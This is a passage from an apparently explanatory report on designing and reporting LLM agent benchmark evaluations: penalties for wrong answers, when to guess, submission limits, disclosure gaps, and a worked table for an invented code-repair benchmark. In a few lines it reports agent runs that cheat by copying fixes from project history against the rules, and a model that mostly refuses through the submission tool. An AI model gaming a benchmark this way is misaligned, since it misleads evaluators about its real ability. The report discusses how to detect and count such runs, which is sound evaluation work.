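With a penalty of w, Gemini scores 11 − 2w and DeepSeek scores 8, so Gemini ranks higher only if w is below 1.5. The penalty should reflect how much harm a mistake would do in practice.

The penalty also determines when an agent should guess. If an answer has probability p of being right and the penalty for a wrong answer is w, submitting it changes the expected score by p − w(1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than w/(1 + w). With a penalty of 1, the agent should submit only if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of one third, the threshold is 25%, so a blind guess among four options gains nothing on average. This calculation covers a single answer and ignores what the agent might learn from the verdict. The agent also needs to be told the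 penalty, because otherwise it can't work out when to submit and may lose points as a result.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a wrong answer. Rani and colleagues count unique flags. Counting every call to the submission tool would give a very different result for a model that uses the tool mostly to refuse, like the one in the UK AI Security Institute's study.

### What to report

Published papers often leave out settings that a reader needs. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two results for the same model on SWE-bench Verified that differed by about ten points. The results came from different harnesses, and the researchers still couldn't tell which one to cite after an afternoon of reading.

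One study scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe the benchmark, harness, model settings, cost and types of failure. Papers on eight agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for papers on four older benchmarks that don't involve agents. None of the eight disclosed the cost of running the models. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so the exact averages are uncertain.

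Their list includes a stopping rule, such as a maximum number of steps, and the rule for combining several runs into one score. It has no separate entry for the submission limit or the wrong-answer message. A paper could therefore get full marks for describing its harness without stating how many answers the agent could submit.

Evaluators may not know that their settings differ from those of others. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation gave no clear preferred setting, so CAISI learned of the difference from transcripts that other evaluators had published. NIST now recommends that benchmark developers specify what agents may use and which rules belong in the prompt. A submission limit would fit in that specification.

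*ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a faster way to train agents, is a good example of clear reporting. It measures results by pass@3, and according to its appendix, each task gets three independent evaluation attempts, each starting from a fresh environment. "Attempt" therefore clearly means a run, and a reader can infer that no verdict passes from one run to the next.

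Kang and colleagues list each limit separately. An agent may take 300 turns and write up to 1,024 tokens per turn, but only 16,384 tokens in the whole run, including its reasoning. An agent that used all 300 turns could therefore write only about 55 tokens per turn on average. A reader who saw only the first two limits would think the agent could write almost 19 times as many tokens. Kang and colleagues also explain in the appendix that an action the harness can't read uses up one turn and that the agent then gets a fixed error message. They keep a log of which training tasks they excluded and why.

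A report needs to explain in the same detail how the evaluators handled technical failures. For example, McFadyen and colleagues limited each model call to 90 minutes and state that they reran every run that reached this limit.

The following table lists what to report, filled in for an invented benchmark of 100 code repairs. An item is marked "source" if a published work asks for it, "example" if a work reports it for its own experiment without asking others to, and "inferred" if it follows from the evidence in earlier sections.

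| Item | Invented entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Submission limit and which answer counts | Three per run, and the run ends at the first correct answer | Inferred |
| Exact message after a wrong answer | "Incorrect. Submissions left: 2", with no test results | Inferred; example in McFadyen and colleagues |
| What the agent knew | It knew the submission limit but not the token budget | Inferred; example for budgets in Kassianik and colleagues |
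| Success by submission number | 260 of 485 first, 40 of 189 second and 15 of 125 third submissions | Inferred |
| Other outcomes | 110 runs with three wrong answers, 50 that ended after one or two, 15 with no answer, 10 with cheating | Source: Moghadasi and Ghaderi on types of failure |
| Runs and how they combine | Five fresh runs per task, 500 in total, averaged | Source: Princeton University, Moghadasi and Ghaderi |
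| Crashes | Eight runs crashed, and a complete new run replaced each one | Inferred; example in McFadyen and colleagues |
| Cheating | Ten runs copied the repair from the project's history, against the rules, and count as failures | Source: NIST on enforcing rules; separate count inferred |
| Budget | Two million tokens per run, including reasoning; 37 runs reached it | Source: Moghadasi and Ghaderi, McFadyen and colleagues; number of runs inferred |
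| Uncertainty by task | 63% success, with a 95% interval from 55% to 71% | Source: Princeton University on variation within tasks; interval inferred |

For the last item, the evaluator should also publish how often the agent solved each task. Suppose it solved 40 tasks in all five runs, 12 in four, 14 in three, 11 in two, 3 in one and 20 in none. From these counts, a reader can calculate the overall success rate (315 of 500 runs, or 63%), pass^5 (40%) and pass@5 (80%).

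They also explain the width of the interval. If the evaluator treated all 500 runs as independent, the interval would be 59% to 67%, which is too narrow because five runs of one task provide less information about new tasks than single runs of five different tasks. NIST's AI 800-3 describes a more elaborate statistical model and applies it to 22 AI models on three benchmarks. In many cases, this method measures the uncertainty more precisely than current methods do.

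If a report gives the number of cheating runs, readers can recalculate the score using a different rule for counting them. Here, the success rate would be 64.3% if the evaluator dropped the ten cheating runs and 65% if it counted them as successes. The choice of rule affects the score on this benchmark much less than it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. NIST suggests that evaluators may find and discard cheating runs when they are rare, and build an automatic check that marks them as failures when they are common.

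Counts by submission number help readers compare results obtained under different submission limits. Suppose another laboratory tests a different model on the same 100 tasks, with one submission per run, and reports 55%. The closer comparison is with the first model's score after one submission, 52% (260 of 500 runs), rather than its published 63%. The second model may be slightly better, but the intervals are too wide to tell.
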